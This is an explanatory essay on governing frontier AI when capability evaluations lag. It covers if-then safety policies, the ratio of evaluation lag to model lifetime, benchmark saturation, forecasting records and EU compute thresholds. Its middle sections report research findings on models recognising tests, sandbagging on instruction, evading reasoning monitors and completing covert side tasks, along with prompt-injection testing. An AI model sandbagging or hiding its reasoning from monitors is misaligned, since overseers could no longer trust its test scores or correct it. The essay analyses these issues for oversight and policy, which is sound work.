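# Governing AI when risk evaluation cannot keep up: compute triggers, hardware controls, required processes, liability and default safeguards

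## How AI rules come to depend on knowing what a model can do

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a company produces by training, in which computers process a vast body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The trained model can write software, answer questions about biology or carry out a long series of steps on the internet. Engineers don't program these abilities individually, so they have no list of them when training ends. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, describes such models as "grown, not built". Researchers learn what a model can do mainly by trying it out.

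Risk evaluation is testing and analysis meant to establish what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what harm could follow. Since 2023 it has become central to AI safety policy. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, promise strong protections for any model found to be dangerous, and lawmakers have begun to build on those promises. This approach assumes that someone will discover the danger in time. Some researchers doubt that this will keep happening, and there is now a body of proposals for rules that would work even if the danger were always discovered too late.

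### The if-then rule

The usual rule is conditional. If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguard Y, and must delay release or even further training until it does. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, works through one example in detail. Capability X, the "tripwire", is the ability to coach a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do that, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

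Much of the appeal is political, because people can sign the same commitment without agreeing on when, or whether, a model will reach the tripwire. Someone who thinks it is a year away can expect real protections soon, while someone who thinks no model will ever reach it can expect to pay for little more than some tests.

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and OpenAI followed that December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Most set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. The law has started to address similar practices. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI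 Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and it described its older if-then policy as the foundation.

### Where a test result decides

That older policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is a useful example because it lays out its steps in order. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's top management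 decides.

Test results, or the prospect of getting them, matter at seven points:

1. Whether OpenAI tracks a danger at all. One of the five criteria is that the company can measure the capability. Some dangers that it cannot yet measure rigorously go on a separate research list, with looser commitments.
2. Whether a release needs the full procedure. Every frontier model meant for the public does. A minor update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, does so only if its capabilities have jumped unexpectedly.
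3. Whether the first round of tests raises an alarm. These are automated, and OpenAI fixes in advance the score that counts as a warning. If a model stays below that score, the group may recommend no further action.
4. Whether to look harder. The group can order a "deep dive", which might mean expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.
5. Whether the model is High or Critical. High means safeguards before release and tighter security during development. Critical means safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified what adequate ones would be.
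6. Whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI tests these as well, and the group can recommend release, ask for more testing or call for stronger protections.
7. Whether the answer changes later. New techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can prompt a fresh evaluation. Confirmation that a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections can, under conditions, lead OpenAI to relax its own.

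The group weighs the scores together with everything else it knows, including how far it trusts the tests, but a model with no adverse finding goes ahead. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more explicit. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the listed capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and release. However, Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches them.

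The hardest case so far for OpenAI's rule came in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early tests of a coming model, Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. As a precaution, before it had a firm finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise the framework itself, which in 2025 it had expected to do before any model got this far.

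OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did well on those too. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying machine. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first alarm and two days after the firm finding.

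### Evaluation lag

The evaluation lag, L, is the number of months between a model coming into use and someone knowing its risks well enough to act on them. T is the number of months the model matters, until its developer withdraws it or newer models make its particular risks irrelevant. The risks are known in time if L is less than T, which leaves an if-then rule T − L months to do any good. If L is 3 and T is 12, the safeguard can be in place for the last nine months. If L is 9 and T is 6, the risks are understood three months too late.

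Permanent lag is the condition in which L is at least as large as T:

L ≥ T

Evaluators in that position may be learning a great deal, but by the time they understand one model, the next has replaced it and they have to start over.

Both quantities are more complicated than a single letter suggests. L differs from risk to risk, so a developer might understand a model's hacking ability on the day of release and its usefulness to a weapons-maker only a year later. If "use" means use by the public, testing before release can reduce L to zero, and apparently did for Astra's cyber capabilities. But use inside the company starts earlier, which matters particularly if a model pursues aims its developer never intended. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that training such a model and using it internally could already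 lead to a loss of control.

T can be misleading for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to copy, run and alter. Copies can circulate for years, which makes T long and permanent lag look unlikely, but a late finding is of little use because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals, as the Carnegie Endowment primer notes.

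Why would L be large? There are three separate causes, and they call for different remedies.

Tests take time. The most informative experiment on biological weapons would give determined novices a laboratory and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model, but nobody can run it. Researchers can run a version with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but it is slow and expensive. So when the Carnegie Endowment surveyed the field in 2024, most evaluators used quick tests that were easier than the real task, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire. A model that passes might or might not be close, and then only the slow tests are left. As models improve, evaluators will need the slow tests more often. More money and staff can shorten this part of L, but they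 can't make cells in a dish grow faster.

Tests are also incomplete, so a prompt result can still be wrong. CFG gives the example of someone trying to prove that a model cannot lie. One lie in a hundred trials disproves the claim, but a hundred honest answers show only that the model did not lie in those hundred situations. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that a test can show the least a model can do but never the most. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw, until other researchers gave the same model better tools and it exploited 71% at the first attempt. OpenAI's framework also treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". More testing narrows the gap between what tests show and what a model can do, but Barnett and Thiergart think it cannot close that gap while evaluators can observe only the model's outward behaviour.

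Some facts about a model do not exist until a great many people use it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that a developer must deploy a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do (quoted in CFG). That could be another case of incompleteness, with the public serving as a very large test team. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at Google DeepMind, gives clearer cases. If many AI agents trade in the same financial market, one failure can set off others. If half an economy relies on one model, a subtle flaw in it appears everywhere the model is used at once. These effects depend on how widely people have adopted the model, so an evaluator testing it alone before release cannot measure them. For facts like these, L is at least as long as adoption takes. If adoption takes up most of T, no testing budget would help.

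How large L is in practice, and whether it is growing relative to T, are matters of live dispute.

### Triggers, proxies and what they cost

Road law has long dealt with a similar problem. The danger of driving depends on speed, attention, skill, weather and who is crossing the road, and police cannot assess all of these for every car before a crash. So a town sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Exceeding the limit is the trigger, the fact that brings a legal duty into force, here the duty to slow down. Speed is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the danger.

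A rule based on a proxy is less precise, meaning that the cases it covers match the dangerous ones less closely. A speed limit is over-inclusive because it makes an alert driver doing 60 on an empty road at dawn slow down, although she endangers nobody. It is also under-inclusive, since it misses a man who reads his messages while driving past a school at 45, within the limit. The limit applies to careful and careless drivers alike so that nobody has to tell them apart first.

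A rule is legitimate if those bound by it, and the public, have good reason to accept the authority of whoever made it and the way it was made. This is separate from how precise the rule is or how well it matches the danger. Drivers may complain about speed limits, but they mostly accept them because an elected council sets and posts the limits, officials must obey them too, and a court will hear complaints. If a local car dealer had picked the same number, the limit would be just as precise, but nobody would owe it any respect. An insurer that set a secret limit for each driver might match the danger far better than road signs do, but drivers would have good reason to object.

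In an if-then rule for AI, the trigger is a test result, which is also a proxy for danger. OpenAI describes its automated evaluations as measuring proxies for whether a model has crossed a threshold. If-then rules and their alternatives therefore all rely on proxies, but they differ in how early the proxy is available and how well it tracks the danger.

Six families of design make a duty depend on something other than a timely capability finding:

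- Compute triggers attach duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, a total that the developer can estimate before training begins.
- Entity-based regulation attaches duties to a company because of its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research, whatever any single model of its can do.
- Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in or around an AI chip that report or limit where or how someone uses the chip, so the control applies without anyone examining the model.
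- Management-based regulation requires a company to plan, document and follow its own safety process, a duty that begins when the company takes up the work.
- Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, and compulsory insurance makes sure the money is there, so the legal consequence follows from the harm.
- Default safeguards are protections that the law requires of every model in a broad class before anyone has shown that a particular one is dangerous.

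CFG wants governments to develop tools including liability and hardware controls because testing alone is not enough. Goemans and colleagues argue for supplementing model testing, which they expect to stay useful, with rules aimed at companies and cloud computing providers.

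## Whether evaluation will always lag

Astra's hacking ability was tested before release, so evaluation did not lag behind public use. Anyone who believes evaluation will always lag has to explain why it is slow elsewhere and why more money, time and skill wouldn't fix it. Some of the proposed explanations would hold at any budget, while others only describe conditions in 2026.

### What a failed test leaves open

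A model may fail a test only because the evaluators asked in the wrong way, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled method for telling when testing has revealed everything a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo exploited all the software flaws it was tested on once it had better tools and several attempts at each. Models can also pick up skills from material they read while working, so a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in testing might learn what it lacks during a real attempt.

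Developers usually allow for this with a safety buffer. They test for an easier ability that ought to come first, and if the model lacks it, they assume they can keep training for a while. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can go wrong. The gap between the easier ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so the dangerous one arrives before the next scheduled test. Or a single breakthrough may produce both at once, leaving no warning.

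Tests therefore never establish a ceiling on a model's abilities, but that doesn't necessarily make them late, because few rules depend on knowing the ceiling. To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators only have to find what attackers could find. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle against amateurs, provided that nobody steals the weights and evaluators have advantages such as a copy of the model without safety training. They don't think current evaluations achieve it. A hostile state could put in more effort than the evaluators, and attackers start with the same access as evaluators when a model's weights are open. If the worry is a model acting on aims of its own, even outdoing every human attacker isn't enough, since the model might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out. The argument for permanent lag holds up well for that risk but is fairly weak for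 misuse by amateurs.

### Models that improve after release

Even a perfect test shows only what people could do with a model when it was tested. Goemans and colleagues use "non-model gains" to mean improvements from something other than a better base model, and they describe three that already matter.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model is run. The user might let it write out a longer chain of reasoning, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. The small open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used recursive self-aggregation, a technique in which a model repeatedly merges its draft answers into better ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, beat Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the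 fragments of text that a model processes. A company's safeguards on its own model don't restrict someone who can get the same performance from a free download.

Systems gain comes from the scaffold, which is the tools, instructions and software that people build around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for an espionage campaign. Scaffolds cost little compared with training a model, and once someone publishes instructions for building one, anyone can follow them.

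Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws or on enhanced pathogens. Goemans and colleagues admit that its size is very hard to estimate. They cite research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Few organisations hold such assets, so this problem is narrower than the other two, but a developer can't test for it alone.

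All three gains weaken the link between training compute and danger, which makes compute a less reliable trigger for rules. For evaluators, they also make L a recurring wait. If a new technique that materially changes what people can do with a released model appears every *g* months, and testing the model with it takes *r* months, the published assessment is out of date for a fraction *r/g* of the time. If *r* is one month and *g* is four, it is out of date a quarter of the time, which a regulator might tolerate. If *r* is as large as *g*, the assessment is never current, even if no one trains a new model. Goemans and colleagues want researchers to develop better measures of non-model gains, and estimates of *r* and *g* would be a useful start.

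They take up the reasonable objection that the base model may still be what limits the danger, since most of the impressive demonstrations, Big Sleep included, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that cheap improvements let many more people reach dangerous abilities, even if the highest level of ability stays at the frontier. That seems right, but it weakens the case for permanent lag. An ability that spreads to small models in 2027 will often be one that evaluators saw in a large model in 2026. They would know about the danger in time, and the difficulty would be stopping it.

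### When tests run out

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. Stanford researchers warned in their 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells continuous testing, so Slater has a commercial reason to call the public benchmarks useless, but AI developers describe similar trouble in their own documents.

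Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

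On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, where human experts average 0.221. Anthropic still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, and treated it as though it had. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus while evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. It met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. This result offers little reassurance because the automatic grader can reject workable designs and pass ones that would never produce a functioning virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

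Anthropic also could not use its test of online influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on people. Biologists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. In another exercise, five PhD-level biologists, working with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of the biologists who were plant pathologists from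 those of the biologists who were not. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2, because it rarely has original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. That may well be correct, but the evidence is mixed, and a different team might have interpreted it differently.

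Saturation can be good news if the test measures a safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has retired two tests of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an agent, because recent models saturate them. On a test of whether users can override a developer's instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts. High scores like these show that known attacks have mostly stopped working, but not how the model would fare against attacks nobody has tried yet.

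If a test of dangerous capability saturates, on the other hand, evaluators can no longer use it to rule the danger out. Saturation can still be a timely warning, and a cautious developer can respond by assuming the model has the capability, as Anthropic did for CB-1. But evaluators then need a harder test for the next threshold and may not have one. In cybersecurity, replacements come quickly. Irregular, a testing company that works with the leading developers, released a new benchmark in June 2026 covering tasks such as reaching a restricted network. In biology, much of the useful evidence still comes from exercises with human experts, which are slow to run and, as the chemists' scores suggest, not very consistent.

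### Tests that models can recognise

Extra time does not help if a model behaves well only during tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a yearly scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In experiments, models have also deliberately performed below their ability, which is called sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

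When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to underperform, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning did not detect this. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the card's limitations to make clear that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected.

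These results show what the models can do when asked. Neither company reports that its model sandbagged without being asked. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no instance of it. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it. That result is less reassuring if Astra could tell it was in a simulation, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its results.

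Some researchers propose to prevent sandbagging by training a model on correct solutions until it performs at its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to work for familiar skills, such as exploiting known types of software flaw, but to fail for skills beyond those of any human, because nobody has correct solutions to train on. If unprompted sandbagging became common, it would be stronger evidence that evaluation will always lag than anything about the pace of AI progress, because evaluators would have no reason to trust a low score, however long they spent testing.

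Companies have their own reasons to produce good scores. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in the summer of 2026, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI developers and testers work under the same competitive pressures, so both come to care more about the score than about what it is supposed to measure. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions until the test ended. Scores can also become less reliable by accident. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had leaked into GPT-4's training data, which made its scores on them harder to interpret. Anthropic uses outside testers but ran most of the evaluations of its September model itself.

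Gasser and colleagues argue that better benchmarks help only temporarily, because they decay too. But they overstate how quickly models adapt when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is still going on. Most current models don't learn permanently from use, as Goemans and colleagues note. They mostly adapt when developers train the next version, so secret questions and independent testers can still help. The remedies that Gasser and colleagues propose also assume that evaluation can be useful in time. They want evaluators with different incentives, regular checks on whether scores still track real harm, and an expiry date for every major test unless someone revalidates it. Their argument is therefore better read as a case for constant maintenance.

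### How evaluators could catch up

Testing could continue after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques, and retest their models when one appears. This would reduce *r*, and a company that runs the model on its own servers could tighten safeguards the same week. Few organisations do this well. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that monitoring after release is underdeveloped and that testing before release gets far more money and attention. This imbalance is evidence of neglect, which governments and companies could correct.

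Some gains are also predictable. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks on a budget of $10 a task, 30% on $100 and 40% on $1,000. Each tenfold increase adds ten points, so evaluators can predict 50% at $10,000 without spending the money, and then consider which criminals could afford that. Researchers are starting to find regular curves of this kind, known as inference scaling laws, and Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting especially promising here. It is less promising for systems gains, because someone may find a better scaffold that shifts the whole curve, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. The example also shows that evaluators don't need to find the most a model can do. They can instead estimate what a person with given resources could get out of it in a given time, and Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly take this approach.

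Governments could help most with asset gains, because they hold many of the assets. Axios reported in July 2026 that US agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. A public institute with access to secret data could run tests that no company can, but the results might be hard to generalise because every such asset is different.

Evaluators can also automate much of the work. OpenAI uses attacker models to generate attempts at breaking its safeguards, and it keeps some of those attackers out of training so that the test measures resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Automated testers should improve as models do, so the progress that shortens T could also shorten L. Barnett and Thiergart, however, fear that if AI systems take over AI research, capabilities could grow faster than human evaluators can follow, and the evaluators might no longer understand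 the research well enough to know what to test for.

Forecasting would help more than any of these if it worked, because a developer who knew what the next model could do would have L at zero or below. But its record is poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of his fellow forecasters expected less. Models reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on a competitive programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution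 to one in September 2026.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey answers with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one clear miss was Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median was 20 points too low. Todd's errors came from hedging between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and from failing to see that, on the kind of curve these scores follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved once he corrected both.

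AI may help here too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Alexander lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chances of another, among the remaining challenges. A regulator would want to ask this kind of question, such as how much the release of a certain model would raise the chance of a major cyberattack, and a good forecast of a benchmark score provides only a small part of the answer.

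### The case for waiting

Errors like these can also be an argument against early regulation. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly. Policymakers who wait may leave society exposed, while those who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful. They don't recommend a policy. People who prefer to wait worry mostly about entrenching bad measures.

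In their view, laws should not be based on guesses. Major legislation takes years to pass and bring into force, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month, so a rule based on early impressions may describe models that are no longer in use. The rule will still be binding, and some companies and officials will have built their work around it and will resist its repeal. If the experts were wrong about the next 18 months, lawmakers are unlikely to pick the right remedy for dangers that nobody has observed. A precautionary rule also does harm that is easy to overlook, because the people hurt by delays to medical or scientific uses are hard to identify.

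While they wait for better evidence, governments can require companies to report incidents, publish their safety practices and protect whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues list China, the European Union and the United States among the jurisdictions that have begun to introduce measures to produce evidence faster. Such measures are useful whatever the evidence eventually shows. Goemans and colleagues consider a related objection, that building alternatives to model testing too soon would spread scarce expertise thin and create inconsistent rules. They answer that waiting until testing has demonstrably failed would leave nothing ready to replace it.

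The case for waiting depends on the evidence arriving while it can still be used. If it does, governments that wait miss the chance to act in the first few months of each model's life, and better rules could justify that delay. If evaluation always lags, a government that waits for the evidence will never act. Supporters of waiting can fairly reply that permanent lag is also a prediction about AI, and that nobody has yet produced the measurements to support it.

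### How to tell a present lag from a permanent one

The evidence so far shows that evaluation currently lags, seriously for some dangers and slightly for others. Two of the arguments for a permanent lag would hold no matter how much was spent on evaluation. Nobody can set an upper limit on what a model acting for itself might do, and nobody could trust the scores of a model that had learned to hide its abilities. The other arguments depend on how fast testers work relative to developers, which can change.

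To find out whether the lag is changing, someone would have to record three dates for every major model and each danger: when people first used the model, when the last discovery was made that changed which safeguards it needed, and when the model stopped mattering. L is the time from the first date to the second, and T is the time from the first to the third. The trend to watch is the ratio L/T over successive generations. Suppose that over three generations L falls from nine months to eight to seven, while T falls from twelve to eight to five. The evaluators get faster each time, but the ratio rises from 0.75 to 1 to 1.4, and the last discovery that changes the third model's safeguards comes two months after that model has stopped mattering.

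A ratio that stays at 1 or above wouldn't prove that the lag is permanent if nobody had tried to lower it. Comparing the ratio with spending on evaluation would be more informative. If budgets and staff grow severalfold and the ratio falls, the lag was due to a lack of resources. If the ratio doesn't move, permanent lag becomes much more plausible, at least for that danger.

The newest models will always look too good on this measure, because nobody has had time to discover their unexpected problems. Researchers would have to compare models at the same age, say six months after release, and keep studying old models after most people have lost interest. They would also need capability tests on which the best models don't already score near the maximum. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had saturated so many benchmarks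 that few data points remained for fitting a trend.

T should cover the whole run of models to which a finding still applies. If T ended with each new release, almost any L would exceed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, and the one for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in between. Findings carry over from one model to the next, however. Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having reached CB-1, so it had the matching safeguards ready for Mythos 5.1 without having to settle the question again. A slow test can therefore still be worth running.

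Developers already publish some of the necessary facts. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A proper record would show which models the revision applied to, how long people had already been using them, and whether the revision changed any safeguard.

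## Rules triggered by training compute

A developer can estimate training compute, the number of operations in a training run, before there is a model to test. That makes it an obvious basis for a legal duty if evaluators may always be late. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The best-known compute trigger is the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

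### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the case for compute triggers that later proposals build on. They start from scaling laws, the finding that text prediction improves in a regular way as training compute increases. Models that predict better can usually do more, so they can cause harm in more ways and more people come to depend on them. They concede that each link is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it as a trigger because the better proxies come too late. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, or count its users before release.

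Training compute is also hard to game. A developer who cuts it and changes nothing else gets a worse model, whereas a developer might arrange a low benchmark score without making the model any less useful. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a cloud company that rents out chips can see how long they ran without seeing the training data or the model's design. And because computation costs money, a high enough threshold excludes universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26.

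A fixed compute threshold protects small developers less over time. Heim and Koessler cite figures showing that the computation a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026.

### Two ways to get the number

For a dense model, in which every parameter helps to process every token, there is a simple estimate:

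training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU line. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of the same year, is not dense. It sends each token through only part of its network, so the estimate uses the 37 billion parameters that are active for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

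6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3 therefore comes out at a third of the EU line, and at less than a tenth of Llama's total.

The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so about 53,000 of them would need a week to complete a run of 10^25 operations. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the developer has to correct for that.

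Heim and three co-authors compared the two methods on 23 models in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both figures, and they would apply the threshold to the geometric mean. A factor of 1.4 doesn't change Llama's legal position, but it could determine whether a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold.

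Outsiders can rarely do either calculation for recent models. Erben and colleagues note that, of the companies that had released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or compute.

### The European rule, step by step

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if its capabilities are high-impact, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Only evaluators could establish that directly, so the Act uses a compute threshold as a shortcut.

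Because the run exceeds 10^25, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know that it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins, since by then it has committed the chips and the money. The Commission could therefore learn of the model at about the time training starts, when there would be little to assess.

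The company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware against attack. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, so publishing the model under an open-source licence does not remove these duties.

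If the company thinks its model is harmless, it can try to rebut the presumption, but it has to argue from what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the same guidelines, adds that the burden of proof lies with the company. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects the model's capabilities. If it rejects the argument, the model counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions.

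The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users. A model like DeepSeek-V3 could come under the rules this way.

Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. That limit looks generous compared with what DeepSeek used to improve its reasoning model, R1. Erben and colleagues put post-training, the further training that follows the main run on text, at about 20% of R1's total compute, and it produced a disproportionately large gain in reasoning. That 20% is a quarter of the compute used before post-training, so an outside company that did the same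 to a downloaded model would stay under the limit.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the rest of the law. It has also been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

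### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI's count, which runs to mid-2025, lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. It puts only two above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative). Several models on the list, including OpenAI's o3, have no numerical estimate.

Many of the estimates are inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch works out how much compute a model with such scores would usually have needed. For models whose compute was public, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch uses it to put Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model could easily be below the 10^25 threshold. A journalist or a rival who suspects that a company should have notified the Commission will therefore often be unable to show it.

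The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is likely to grow quickly, because the compute used to train frontier models has been increasing four- to fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either deal with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

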